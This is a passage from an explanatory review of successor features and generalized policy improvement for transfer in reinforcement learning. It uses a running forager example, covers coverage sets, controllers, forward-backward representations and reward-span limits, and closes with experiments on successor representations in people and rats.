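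Barreto and colleagues called a set of policies that leads to good behaviour across tasks through GPI a "behavioural basis", and left open how to find one. Their later commuting example shows how much a single policy can matter. On a day when the agent wants both coffee and food, its best route goes from home to café A, then to café B, then to the office. The agent knows three routes, none of which is this one, but one of them goes through a park to café A and then on to café B. The agent can therefore walk straight to café A and join that route there. Without that route, it would never go from one café to the other.

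### A best policy for every weighting

The safest approach is to store an optimal policy for every weighting. There are infinitely many weightings, but many share the same optimal policy. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weighting considered. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, a forager starting at J needs only three policies, with totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6.3, 6.3). The third is optimal when food's weight is between 0.37 and 0.63.

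Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, go further and compute all the totals an agent can achieve from each state, under any policy. These totals form a solid shape, and each corner belongs to a policy that is optimal for some reward. For the forager at J, the shape has five corners. The extra two are (9, 0) and (0, 9), which are best when food and water are both harmful and the forager should delay the loss. An agent with this shape could find an optimal policy for any weights, positive or negative. But the method needs an accurate model of the environment, and Brantley and colleagues say their implementation doesn't scale to large, unknown environments.

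Coverage sets come from *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which an agent has several reward functions whose relative importance can change. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows that this is the same problem as transfer with successor features. If each reward feature is an objective, the expected returns are the successor features ψ, so an algorithm for one problem also works for the other.

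The multi-objective literature also shows that a coverage set can leave out options on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option beats on every count. Suppose the oasis held only 5 units of food and 5 of water, which is 4.5 of each from J. This route would be on the frontier, because the forager couldn't get more of one without getting less of the other. But no non-negative weighting would choose it, because either the berry patch or the spring is always worth at least 5, so it would not be in the coverage set. A forager that needed both food and water would still want this route.

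### Choosing what to practise next

Alegre and colleagues build a coverage set with *optimistic linear support*, a method they adapted from multi-objective learning. The agent repeatedly looks for the weighting where a new policy could help most, then trains on that weighting.

The forager first learns its food policy and its water policy, which are for the extreme cases where only food or only water counts. If food's share of the weight is x, the food policy is worth 10x and the water policy is worth 10(1 − x). The two lines cross at x = 0.5, where both policies are worth 5. A point like this, where the best stored policy changes, is called a *corner weight*.

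The forager then works out the most a new policy could add at the corner. It already has the best policies for food alone and water alone, so it knows no policy can collect more than 10 of either. At equal weights, a new policy could therefore be worth at most 10, which is 5 more than it has now. It practises with equal weights and finds the oasis route, worth 6.3.

There are two new corners, at x = 0.63 and x = 0.37. The forager has also learned that food and water together cannot exceed 12.6. At x = 0.63, it could collect at most 10 of food and 2.6 of water, worth about 7.26, or 0.96 more than its best stored policy. It trains at both corners, finds no better policy and stops. It has trained on five weightings and kept three policies.

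A theorem that Cheng proved in 1988 lets the forager ignore all weightings except the corners. Between two corners, the same stored policy is always the best available, so the stored value follows a straight line. The best possible value is the highest of many straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two values is therefore largest at one of the corners.

This also gives the forager a much better guarantee than the earlier theorem based on the distance between weights. Under that theorem, it needed about 140 policies to be sure of losing less than 1 on every mixture. Here it needs only three, so it can be sure before practising the last two corners. Both guarantees assume that it learns perfectly, but the new one is based on the totals its policies achieve rather than mainly on the distance between weights.

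Alegre and colleagues prove that the method ends with a complete coverage set, and that GPI is then optimal for every weighting considered. The second result follows easily, since the set contains an optimal policy for each of these weightings and GPI is never worse than any policy in the set. But the agent then no longer needs to combine policies, because it could pick the best stored one for the task and follow it throughout.

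GPI is useful while the agent has learned only part of the coverage set. In one test, a submarine on a grid had to weigh the value of sunken treasures against the time needed to reach them. After learning only three policies, the agent could use GPI to reproduce every policy in the set. In another test, a simulated arm had to balance its distances to four targets. GPI did much better than the best single policy until the agent had learned five policies, which were enough to solve the problem.

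A rival method, which always had the agent practise the task on which its policies scored lowest, stopped improving too early in both tests. A low score can mean that no behaviour does well on that task, in which case practice would not help. Optimistic linear support instead chooses tasks by how much the agent could still improve on them.

The main drawback is that the number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre and colleagues also consider only non-negative weights that add up to 1, because the scale of the rewards doesn't affect which policy is best. That is a good reason to fix the sum, but ruling out negative weights removes every task in which a feature is something to avoid. Adding a copy of each feature with its sign reversed would restore these tasks but double the number of features.

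### One policy per feature

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) identifies conditions under which an agent needs only as many policies as there are features. Each feature must be either absent or present in a fixed amount, and absent on the first move. The agent must also be able to collect each feature without collecting the others. It then learns one policy per feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on the rest. The paper calls these *independent policies* and proves that GPI over them earns the highest possible total reward for every weighting of the features.

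The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the dynamics are deterministic, because chance could push the agent into something it was trying to avoid. The second is that the total is undiscounted, so a policy that collects everything slowly counts as much as one that does so quickly. Alver and Precup settled for this result because they thought that guaranteeing optimal behaviour would require policies for infinitely many weightings. The coverage set shows that this is too pessimistic, at least in small worlds, because three routes are enough to cover the forager's infinitely many mixtures of needs.

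A test of the idea used a ten-by-ten grid with five red and five green items, in episodes of 50 moves. One agent had learned two policies, each of which sought one colour and avoided the other. A second agent had learned the pair that earlier studies usually used, in which each policy seeks one colour and ignores the other. The 17 test weightings of the two colours covered every combination of signs except two negatives. The first agent did well on all of them, and giving it up to three more policies made no difference. The second did poorly when one colour had a positive weight and the other a negative one.

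Agents trained only on positive rewards can avoid things, as found earlier, but they may do it much less well than agents that have practised avoidance. A policy that ignores green items will run into some of them later, whatever the agent does now. When green items are harmful, GPI counts these future collisions against every red item the agent might go for, even though the agent would probably steer around many of them. Independent policies don't cause this problem because they have no such collisions.

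The forager already has one policy that collects food without water and another that collects water without food, but GPI still misses the oasis. The forager's environment violates the conditions because a site can hold 7 or 10 units of food and the first move can already yield food. Its trip also ends at the first site it reaches, whereas an agent on the grid that wants both colours can pick up one item and then another. Independent policies also did poorly when Alegre and colleagues tested them in a four-room environment with discounted returns, which the researchers attribute to the guarantee not covering discounting.

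### Changing the weights along the way

In the option keyboard, the second learner acts as a *controller* that can change the weights during a task. Barreto and colleagues compare the stored policies to piano keys and each weighting to a chord. The controller can choose new weights at every step, or keep the current ones until GPI selects a special action that ends their use. Ordinary GPI is the case where the weights stay fixed for the whole task.

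The forager can reach the oasis with only its food and water policies if the controller supplies negative weights at J and positive ones at C. Both weights must be negative at J because, if either is positive, 10 units now are worth more than 9 units later. Success therefore depends on which weightings the controller can choose. Alver and Precup also trained a controller, but gave it only five weightings, none with two negative weights, so it could never have sent the forager to the oasis. The controller in the original foraging world had eight weightings, including (−1, −1).

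The controller's weights also no longer describe what the forager needs. The forager is hungry and thirsty at J, and the controller uses negative weights only because they make GPI pick the right move.

The controller has to be learned, which isn't worthwhile in a world as small as the forager's. If the controller tries weightings in random directions, a quarter of them will send the forager Ahead from J and about 12% will send it Ahead from C, so only 3% of trips will reach the oasis. A forager that moved at random would reach it on 11% of trips.

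In larger worlds, a controller can greatly reduce the learning needed because it can keep one weighting for many steps. Barreto and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded only for reaching a target, which moved each time the robot got there. An agent that had to learn to control the forces on all eight joints directly made little progress because it rarely reached the target by chance. The researchers therefore first taught the robot to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart. A controller that switched between these three skills learned faster, even counting the time needed to learn to walk. Controllers that could also combine the skills to walk in other directions did better still. With more directions to choose from, they took longer to learn but performed better in the end.

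### The smallest set that is enough

With a controller, the agent only has to store enough policies for some sequence of weights to produce the best behaviour, rather than every policy that might be best. The forager needs only one policy, which is different from the two it started with.

Suppose the forager has stored only the oasis route, which goes Ahead from both J and C. Turning left or right at J is a single departure from this route, so ψ already includes the exact result. Ordinary GPI can therefore find the best behaviour for any non-negative weighting. The food and water policies are worse because the oasis is two departures away from both.

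| Stored policies | Method | Return from J, w = (1, 0) | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water | GPI | 10 | 5 | −4.5 |
| Oasis | GPI | 10 | 6.3 | −5 |
| Food, water and oasis | GPI | 10 | 6.3 | −4.5 |
| Food and water | Best controller | 10 | 6.3 | −4.5 |
| Oasis | Best controller | 10 | 6.3 | −4.5 |

The oasis route does slightly worse than the original pair when everything is harmful. Under GPI, the best choice of policies therefore depends on which weightings the forager is likely to face, but either choice works with a good enough controller.

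Alegre and colleagues' 2025 method finds such a set automatically. The agent first learns a policy for equal weights, then trains a controller on a series of corner weights. Next it looks for actions that would earn more than anything the controller can do. If it finds any, its stored policies are incomplete, so it learns a new one for the weighting with the largest shortfall. It then removes any redundant policies and repeats the process until it finds no more shortfalls. The forager would learn the oasis route first and then stop.

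Alegre and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every non-negative weighting and never needs more policies than the coverage set contains. For the proof, they assume that the agent learns every policy perfectly and finds an optimal controller whenever one exists. In their experiments, they approximated this by limiting the controller to five rounds of training at a time and checking for better actions in a sample of past experience.

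Sometimes the set of behaviours that must be learned is no smaller than the coverage set. Alegre and colleagues give the example of an environment of separate corridors, where the best corridor depends on the weighting. The agent cannot produce the best behaviour in a new corridor by combining policies for the others.

The agent also has to learn more than its stored policies. To be sure of optimal behaviour, it has to train the controller on the corner weights of the whole coverage set, so a large coverage set still means many training tasks. Alegre and colleagues expect each of these tasks to be easier than learning a policy from scratch, because the controller may need only a few different weightings. One of their motorway drives supports this. The controller kept its weights roughly constant for the first ten steps, while the car kept switching between steering, accelerating and idling.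 The controller then switched to a policy for driving in the right-hand lane, and ten steps later returned to the first policy to speed up. Across the robot-arm tests, total computing time was similar to or lower than that of the competing methods.

Choosing the training tasks carefully did not always matter much. A version that picked them at random also did well in the ore-collecting environment, but it did worse on the motorway. In the robot-arm tests, its disadvantage shrank as the researchers added targets. They attribute this to the additional features, which give the controller more ways to combine its policies.

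In these experiments, one network held all the base policies and took the weights as input, so learning a new base policy meant training this network on another weighting. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes zero-shot methods that replace the finite set of base policies with a single policy that takes any task's weights as input. Di Ventura and colleagues see this as a choice between searching among behaviours when a task arrives and doing more of the work in training. But even a single network has to be trained on some weightings more than others.

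### Beyond weighted sums

A controller can also handle some tasks whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Alegre and colleagues prove that their set of policies is sufficient if, in every state, the best action for the new task is also the best action for some weighting of the features, which can differ from state to state.

They tested this on a grid with two types of item, where the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other. No fixed weights can express this rule, but the agent can follow it by seeking the first type and avoiding the second until the first has run out. A controller learned the task with either their policies or independent policies, but it learned faster with theirs. An agent that learned the task from scratch failed. Alver and Precup had set a similar task, in which the agent that learned from scratch eventually matched the controller,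 so the controller's advantage may be mainly speed. In both studies, the researchers trained a new controller for the new task, so neither result was zero-shot.

Some tasks are impossible for any controller, however many policies the agent stores. Alegre and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample, and a similar one works for the forager. Suppose that it can also go home from C with nothing, that the oasis holds only 4 units of food and 4 of water, and that food and water are useful only together. The oasis is then the only site worth visiting, but no weighting makes it the best choice. With weights of (1, 1), the oasis is worth 8 and the berry patch 10. With weights of (−1, −1), the oasis is worth −8 and going home is worth 0. Unequal weights also favour the berry patch, the spring or going home. More policies would not help, because the trip ends at the oasis and no later policy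 can change what the oasis is worth. The forager would need another feature that records when it has both food and water.

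## Goals that the features cannot express

A good set of policies can't make up for features that leave out something the reward depends on. The forager in the last example needs a feature for having food and water together, but its features only record them separately. It can still use the weights that come closest to the true reward, which is sometimes good enough.

### Food and water that count only together

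Suppose again that each step is worth the smaller of the food and water it brings. The berry patch and the spring are then worth 0, and the oasis, with its original 7 units of each, is worth 7. If the forager fits its weights to these three rewards by linear regression, it gets about w = (0.25, 0.25). With these weights, it overvalues the berry patch and the spring at 2.5 each and undervalues the oasis at 3.5.

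| Route from J | Value under the fitted weights | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.5 | 0 |
| Right | 2.5 | 0 |
| Ahead, then the food or water policy | 2.25 | 0 |
| Ahead, then the oasis policy | 3.15 | 6.3 |

With only the food and water policies, the forager goes Left and earns 0. If it has also stored the oasis policy, the same weights send it to the oasis and it earns the full 6.3. It estimates that route at only half its true value, but still chooses it because that estimate is the highest.

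The oasis route has the highest estimate only because the oasis is rich. If the oasis held 4 units of each, regression would give weights of about 0.12, and the forager would value the berry patch at 1.2 and the oasis route at 0.9. It would turn left and earn 0 instead of 3.6, even though it has the oasis policy stored. Weights of (−1, −1) would send it to the oasis, because that route would have the smallest discounted total. A learned controller could find those weights, which regression on the rewards would never produce.

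The fit also depends on where the forager has been. If it has only followed its food and water policies, every reward it has received is 0. The best fit is then w = (0, 0), which gives it no reason to prefer one action over another.

### Two springs with the same features

In the first case, the forager could work out the reward from its features, though not by adding them up. Now suppose a fourth path from J leads Back to a second spring, whose water is salty. The features are (0, 10) at both springs. A forager short of salt gains 10 at the salty spring and nothing elsewhere.

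No weights can make the forager prefer one spring to the other, since each is worth ten times the weight on water. More policies wouldn't help, because going Back and going Right have the same successor features. A controller wouldn't help either, because it can only set the weights.

The forager may not notice the problem. If it visits both springs equally often, water brings 10 on half the trips and nothing on the other half. Regression treats this variation as noise and estimates an average of about 5. The forager can see which spring it is at, and needs this information to navigate, but the difference between the springs affects its values only through φ.

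### How much an agent can lose

Barreto and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper that GPI still has a guarantee when the reward lies outside the span. Let r be the true reward, r_w the weighted sum of features that the agent uses in its place, and r_j the reward of trained task j. Then for every state and action

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r_w‖ + min_j ‖r_w − r_j‖ + ε)

Here ‖ ‖ is the largest difference between two rewards over all states and actions. The last two terms in the brackets come from the earlier theorem, with the distance now between rewards instead of weights. The new first term is the distance from the true reward to the one the agent uses, and it is zero when the true reward is inside the span.

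If this distance is δ, then by the same argument as in the earlier proof, using the wrong reward can lower the agent's expected return by up to 2δ/(1 − γ). This is in addition to what the agent loses by not having the best policy for r_w.

When food and water have value only together, δ is about 3.5, the error at the oasis. If the forager has stored the oasis policy, which is optimal for the fitted weights, the theorem limits its loss to 20 × 3.5 = 70. But it could lose at most 6.3 from J under any policy, and it actually loses nothing. For the salty spring, no choice of weights can bring δ below 5, because the two springs have the same estimated reward but their true rewards differ by 10. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for rewards that are almost weighted sums of the features. A small error in fitting the reward can cause only a small loss, which is why Barreto and colleagues expect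 performance to decline gradually outside the span.

In one of their tests, two of the four object types always had the same reward during training. The losses were usually small, which fits this expectation. The training tasks, written as the rewards for the four types, were 1000, 0100, 0011 and 1100. The last task is the sum of the first two, so the agent had only three independent features.

The agent should lose more when more of the reward depends on the missing distinction. If the third type is worth 1 and the fourth −1, the closest fit gives 0 to both. The agent then ignores them, but it can still collect the first two types. If only the last two types counted, it would have no basis for choosing its actions.

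### Recording outcomes instead of totals

*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2023) drops the weighted sum and lets the reward be any function R of the features. The agent then needs to know more than the expected total of each feature. Suppose one path leads to either the berry patch or the spring with equal chances, and another leads to a small oasis with 5 units each of food and water. Both paths have ψ = (5, 5), but if each unit of food counts only when paired with a unit of water, the first path is worth 0 and the second is worth 5.

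Their agent therefore learns how often each possible list of features will occur, with later occurrences counting for less. They write this as ξ^π(s, a, φ). An action's value is then

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_φ R(φ) ξ^π(s, a, φ)

On the oasis route from J, the forager meets the features (0, 0) once and (7, 7) one step later, which counts as 0.9 times. This gives the correct value, 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The agent can still use GPI, and GPI's guarantee no longer has a term for distance from the span of weighted sums. But with GPI the agent still looks only one action ahead. With just the food and water policies, the forager would correctly value every route from J at 0 and have no reason to go Ahead.

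The researchers tested the method in four connected rooms with orange and blue objects, each a box or a triangle. Every agent learned 300 tasks in turn. In one set of tasks, the rewards for colour and shape added up. In the other, each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward, so an orange box could be valuable even if blue boxes and orange triangles were harmful. The new method did better than ordinary successor features on both sets. Since the agents kept learning during each task, this is evidence of faster learning, not of zero-shot ability.

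The method does nothing for the salty spring, because R must give the same reward to the same features.

### One feature for every state

If every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, an agent can express any reward that depends only on the state it arrives in. Each feature's weight is then the reward for arriving in its state. With separate features for the berry patch, the clearing, the oasis and each spring, the forager could express a need for salt, a need for food and water together, or a wish to avoid the hawk over the clearing.

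This is Dayan's representation, with the same enormous tables. The agent has to learn each weight separately, so when it finds that one berry patch has gone bad, it learns nothing about the others.

It also needs more behaviours. Di Ventura and colleagues showed this in a four-room grid of 104 squares, small enough to calculate every source of error exactly. They divided the grid into blocks and gave each block a feature. As the blocks became smaller, the loss from rewards the features couldn't express fell to zero. But with a fixed number of stored policies, the loss from not having the right policy rose, because the same few policies had to serve many more tasks. When they used one model that took the task as input, its learning errors grew instead. The total error stayed similar because the extra features mostly replaced one source of error with another.

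### A few features that reflect the layout

Some sets of features do much better than others of the same size. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist*, a 2023 paper by Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, gives the example of a ring of places where an agent can step either way. Suppose there are twelve places, arranged like the hours on a clock. One feature per place would take twelve features, but two are enough to reach any of them:

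φ(s) = (cos θ, sin θ)

where θ is the angle of place s. To send the agent to 3 o'clock, we use the features of 3 o'clock as the weights. The reward at each place is then the cosine of its angle from the goal, which is 1 at the goal, 0.87 on either side of it and −1 on the opposite side. The agent always takes the shorter way round. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the agent again has the wrong reward and the right behaviour, this time for every goal.

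However, this works only for single goals. If 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock are equally rewarding, their features cancel out, so the weights are (0, 0) and the agent has no reason to move.

Features can describe the state accurately and still be unable to express some goals. In a maze, an agent's coordinates (x, y) give its exact position, but a weighted sum of them is always highest at an edge, so no weights can make the agent stop in the middle.

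The sine and cosine work because they change slowly from each place to the next. Mathematicians call such functions *Laplacian eigenfunctions*. For a function f, take its value at a state and subtract its average value at the next state under some exploratory policy. If the result is the same multiple of f everywhere, so that

f(s) − E[f(s′)] = λ f(s)

then f is an eigenfunction, and a small λ means that it changes slowly. On the ring, if the agent moves at random, the average of the cosine over the two neighbouring places is 0.87 times its value in the middle, so λ is about 0.13.

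A neural network can learn features like these from recorded movements, without rewards. Training makes the features of consecutive states similar and keeps those of randomly chosen states different, since otherwise every state would end up with the same features. The agent then practises on tasks with random weights, using one network that takes the weights as input, as Borsa and colleagues did.

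Slowly changing features mostly capture the large-scale layout. Two springs a few steps apart would have almost the same feature values, so an agent with few features might still confuse them.

### Forward-backward representations

The forward-backward representations mentioned earlier learn the features and their successor features together. The method starts from Dayan's discounted visit counts, written M^π(s, a, s′) because they now depend on the first action too. If r(s′) is the reward for arriving at s′, then

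Q^π(s, a) = Σ_{s′} M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′)

This is exact for every such reward, but M is far too large to store. The method therefore approximates each entry by multiplying two short lists of numbers:

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here z describes a policy, and ρ(s′) is the proportion of the training data that comes from s′. The product F · B is large if action a, followed by policy z, tends to lead to s′. We can now put this approximation into the formula for Q. F doesn't depend on s′, so it moves outside the sum, just as w did in the derivation of successor features:

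Q^{π_z}(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ_{s′} ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′)

The remaining sum is the average of reward times B that describes the new task. Call it z_r.

The last step is to represent policies and tasks with the same kind of list. During training, policy z learns to take the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the agent sets z equal to z_r, this is the action with the highest value under the policy's own estimates. Ordinary policy improvement can't improve such a policy, so it is optimal if the estimates are exact.

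Training F and B requires no rewards. For randomly chosen z, training adjusts them so that the visits predicted at one step equal a visit to the next state plus γ times the visits predicted from that state.

In theory, an agent with exact F and B has an optimal policy for every reward. In a continuous environment, though, an exact match would need infinitely long lists. With lists of length d, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d features in B, even though the designer no longer has to choose those features.

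For the forager, B could take the place as its input and give the two springs different features, if the lists are long enough. If the designer gave B only the amounts of food and water, the springs would again have identical features. Restricting the input can also be useful. When B receives only an agent's position, for example, the network has less to learn and can still handle rewards that depend on position in any way.

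Researchers call networks like these *behavioural foundation models*, by analogy with language and image models that are trained once on broad data and given tasks later.

### The 2023 comparison

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten ways of learning features for successor features. They used 13 tasks in four simulated environments, including reaching places in a maze and making a two-legged body walk, run or flip. The agents first trained on fixed records of movement that contained no rewards. In the three environments with moving bodies, they then received 10,000 sample rewards for each task and acted without further learning. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the score that TD3, a standard method, achieved when trained on the same data with that task's rewards.

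Forward-backward representations averaged 81%, and 85% on the most favourable of three datasets. Laplacian features came second with 74%. The other methods were inconsistent. Features that an autoencoder learned by compressing and reconstructing the state failed in the maze, where the state was already a pair of coordinates. Random features did surprisingly well on a four-legged body.

At the time, this was good evidence that one network could work for many rewards that were not used in training. But all the environments were deterministic, and most of the tasks were ordinary movements that suited the agent's body, so the experiment is weaker evidence about arbitrary rewards.

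The data also came from agents built to explore widely. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, found that forward-backward agents do much worse with small or narrow datasets. During training, the agent estimates the outcome of the action it currently rates highest. If the data don't contain that action, nothing corrects an estimate that is too high. In one test, the researchers removed every leftward move from the maze data but left enough to solve both tasks. The standard agent failed at both, while an agent that lowered its estimates for actions missing from the data solved them.

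An agent may also have no sample of rewards to start from. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* describes an agent that has to find its weights by acting, and tries policies whose features it is still unsure about. On a nine-by-nine grid with nine features, the agent behaved optimally after 100 to 150 steps. But it explored only as far as its features required, so when each feature covered a block of squares, it needed just one visit anywhere in the block and had no reason to look in the corners. A forager exploring this way would have no reason to try the second spring once it knew the first.

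### Which features are best

The comparison showed which features worked but not why. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) mathematically derives the features that give the highest expected return, without assuming that the new rewards are weighted sums of those features. The analysis covers tasks with a random reward for every state and action, tasks with a single random goal, and tasks with scattered random rewards and penalties. The same features are best for all three families of tasks.

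The best features are the rewards for which the choice of action matters most. Among rewards of the same overall size, these are the ones with the largest *advantages*. The advantage of an action is how much more it earns than the average action of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. If the forager gets the same amount of rain wherever it goes, a feature for rain doesn't help it choose an action, even if it likes rain a lot.

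The features an agent needs depend partly on the discount factor γ. If γ is close to 1, the agent needs features that capture broad differences between regions. If γ is close to 0, it only has to compare rewards within immediate reach, so it needs features that capture fine local differences, which Laplacian features tend to blur.

In a deterministic world with γ close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, where Δ is the Laplacian and the star means running the dynamics backwards in time. Laplacian features come from Δ + Δ*. The two sets of features are the same if the agent's movements look the same forwards and backwards, which is never true of bodies with momentum. Even so, Laplacian and forward-backward features are closer to the best ones than the others in the 2023 comparison, which may explain why they did well.

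Ollivier proves these results only for policies close to the reference policy, and it is unclear how far they extend to other policies. The paper also gives no method for learning the best features. Prediction error doesn't help in choosing them, because for random rewards and single goals the average error in the Bellman equation depends only on the number of independent features.

Even with the best features, one limit remains. In Ollivier's words, "the task encoding is linear", so the weights for the sum of two rewards are the sum of their separate weights. If a reward has weights of zero, the agent can't respond to it, even as part of another task. Suppose the salty spring is worth 5 more than the forager expects and the fresh one 5 less. If the forager has visited both equally often, these differences cancel out and add nothing to the weights, even if both are made a hundred times as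 large.

### Encodings that are not linear

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier proposed *auto-regressive features* in 2025 to get around this limit. As Ollivier describes them, the agent first works out a coarse description of the task, then uses finer features that depend on that description. For example, the forager's first number might record whether a task is mainly about the springs or the berry patch. If it is about the springs, the second number could compare the salty spring with the fresh one. Otherwise, it could compare the berry patch with the oasis. Two fixed features could not capture the first distinction and both comparisons.

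The encoding is no longer linear, because adding two rewards can change the first number, which determines what the second one means. But the encoding would still leave out one of the comparisons in a task where both matter.

In 2024, Frans and colleagues introduced another approach, which does not represent goals as weighted sums of features. A transformer reads a sample of states with their rewards and compresses it into a short list of numbers, and a second network learns to act well given that list. The training rewards include single goals, weighted sums and the outputs of random neural networks. The agent is not limited to rewards within the span of a fixed set of features, but it relies on new tasks resembling its training tasks.

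Di Ventura and colleagues point out that compressing rewards in this way can give different rewards the same list. The agent must then behave identically for all of them, so if their best behaviours differ, it will act suboptimally for some of them.

A separate difficulty with learned features has been called "the curse of φ". An agent usually learns its features before its successor features, so it may choose features whose long-run totals are hard to predict. A 2026 method called TD-JEPA trains both together to reduce this problem.

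### Practising tasks that behaviour can affect

Longer lists of features widen the span but can make training harder. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, trace part of the difficulty to the random weights used to train these agents. A body can only move in certain ways, so the feature totals of its possible behaviours differ in relatively few directions. If they differ in 2 directions, a random set of weights has on average 4% of its squared length in those directions when there are 50 features, and 0.2% when there are 1,000. Almost every behaviour then earns about the same reward, so the agent can't tell good ones from bad.

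To fix this, they take the practice tasks from the data. They cut a stretch out of a recorded movement, add up its discounted features and use the normalized total as the weights of a task. They then fit a probability distribution to many such sets of weights and draw new tasks from it. This improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average across three simulated bodies and several ways of learning features. It did better than random weights in 13 of 15 tests and about as well in the other two. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents that practised on random weights almost completely failed on two of the bodies, while agents trained with the new method stayed fairly stable.

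Mixing some random tasks back in generally made performance worse, so a narrower range of practice was better for these tests. But all the tests involved movements such as walking and jumping, which resemble those in the data. The method could also leave some kinds of task unpractised. The forager's food and water totals are never negative, so its practice tasks would never have negative weights, and it would not practise avoiding anything. This is less of a problem with learned features, which usually take both signs. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that changing how the agent chooses its practice tasks does not let it represent a reward outside the features' span.

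### Adjusting the behaviour after the first attempt

An agent's network can contain a good behaviour that the agent fails to select. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, start from the usual z_r and search nearby for a policy description z with a higher estimated return. The search uses the existing data and leaves the network unchanged.

To estimate a policy's return, the method compares how often the policy would visit each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data. F and B already contain this ratio, which is approximately (1 − γ) F̄(z) · B(s, a), where F̄(z) is the average of F over the starting states. Multiplying each recorded reward by its ratio and averaging the results gives the estimate. The search also penalizes moving too far from z_r. The method led to consistent gains on tasks that included controlling a simulated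 humanoid and reaching distant goals.

The search can correct a poor choice of policy, but it adds little information about the reward. Substituting the ratio into the average gives an estimated return of (1 − γ) F̄(z) · z_r, which still depends on the reward only through z_r. Two rewards with the same z_r therefore lead to the same search, apart from some adjustments that keep the ratios positive and stable. The agent in effect compares many policies under one set of weights, much as GPI does.

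The agent has to learn something new about the task to recover what the features miss. Asadulaev and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Sikchi and colleagues that splits an action's value into two parts. One part comes from the weighted sum of features, and the other is the value of the leftover reward, r − φ · w, which another network learns from fresh experience. Because this network takes the state as input, it could learn that the forager does better at the salty spring than the weights predict.

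The agent then uses the corrected values to adjust z, so it still chooses among the behaviours its original network can produce. If that network's only features are food and water, no z makes the forager prefer one spring over the other, so it could learn exactly what the salt is worth and still have no policy for seeking it.

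## How people and animals handle new combinations of goals

Engineers know what their agents have stored, but researchers have to infer from behaviour what a person or a rat has stored. This is hard because a planner with a full model and an agent that reuses old predictions often make the same choice. The most useful experiments are therefore those where the two should choose differently.

### When rewards change and when routes change

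In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people rely on a successor representation, which adapts at once to new rewards but not to new dynamics. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of pictures, one leading through a middle picture to a large reward and the other to a small one. They then saw only the second half of each sequence again, sometimes with a change. Either the two rewards had swapped places, or each middle picture now led to the other's ending. Finally, they said which starting picture they preferred.

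Swapping the rewards and swapping the endings both make the other starting picture the better one. Someone who had stored only values would keep the old preference, because the starting pictures never reappeared before the final question. A planner would adapt equally well to both changes. Someone with only a successor representation would adapt to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped endings.

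People changed their preferences in both cases, but significantly more when the rewards had swapped. They also took longer to answer when the endings had swapped. Neither planning nor a successor representation alone predicts this pattern, but a mixture of the two fitted it well.

A second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle, tested whether people simply learn new routes more slowly than new rewards. In one condition, a large new reward changed the best choice at the second step but left every route the same. This makes old successor features out of date, as when the forager's best choice at C becomes the oasis. A planner who is slow only at learning routes should have no trouble here, but people did about as badly as when the routes changed. The odds that they switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a simple reward change as after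 a route change, and 1.9 times as high as after a change in the best second choice.

Researchers still take the slow-learning explanation seriously. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) describes a similar task, with 130 people in one of its groups. It also simulates a planner that learns rewards three times as fast as it learns routes.

Brain recordings also suggest that people and animals predict what comes next, but they provide less evidence about how. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular location. If the rat keeps running along a track in one direction, the cells begin to fire before it reaches that location. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2017 that these cells encode a successor representation, which would produce this shift. *Sleep strengthens successor representations of learned sequences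 in humans* (2026) reports that when people who had learned a sequence of pictures looked at one of them, their brain activity revealed the category of the next picture. It did not reveal the picture after that, so a one-step model could explain the result as well as a successor representation could.

### Choosing among old solutions

These experiments changed the rewards directly, whereas GPI is a method for handling new weights. Tomov, Schulz and Gershman tested GPI in people in 2021 with a two-step choice task. The layout stayed the same, but the weights on several features changed from trial to trial, and people saw the weights before they chose. For example, someone might train on trials where they were hungry, w = (1, 0, 0), and trials where they were groggy, w = (0, 1, 0), then be tested on a single trial where they were hungry, groggy and looking for fun, w = (1, 1, 1).

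A planner would find the best route for the new weights, and someone with a universal value function would extend the values learned for similar weights. Someone using GPI would evaluate the old routes under the new weights. In several experiments, people tended to choose whichever old route did better on the new task, even when a better new route was available. Each person had only one test trial, so they could not have learned this choice by practising the new task.

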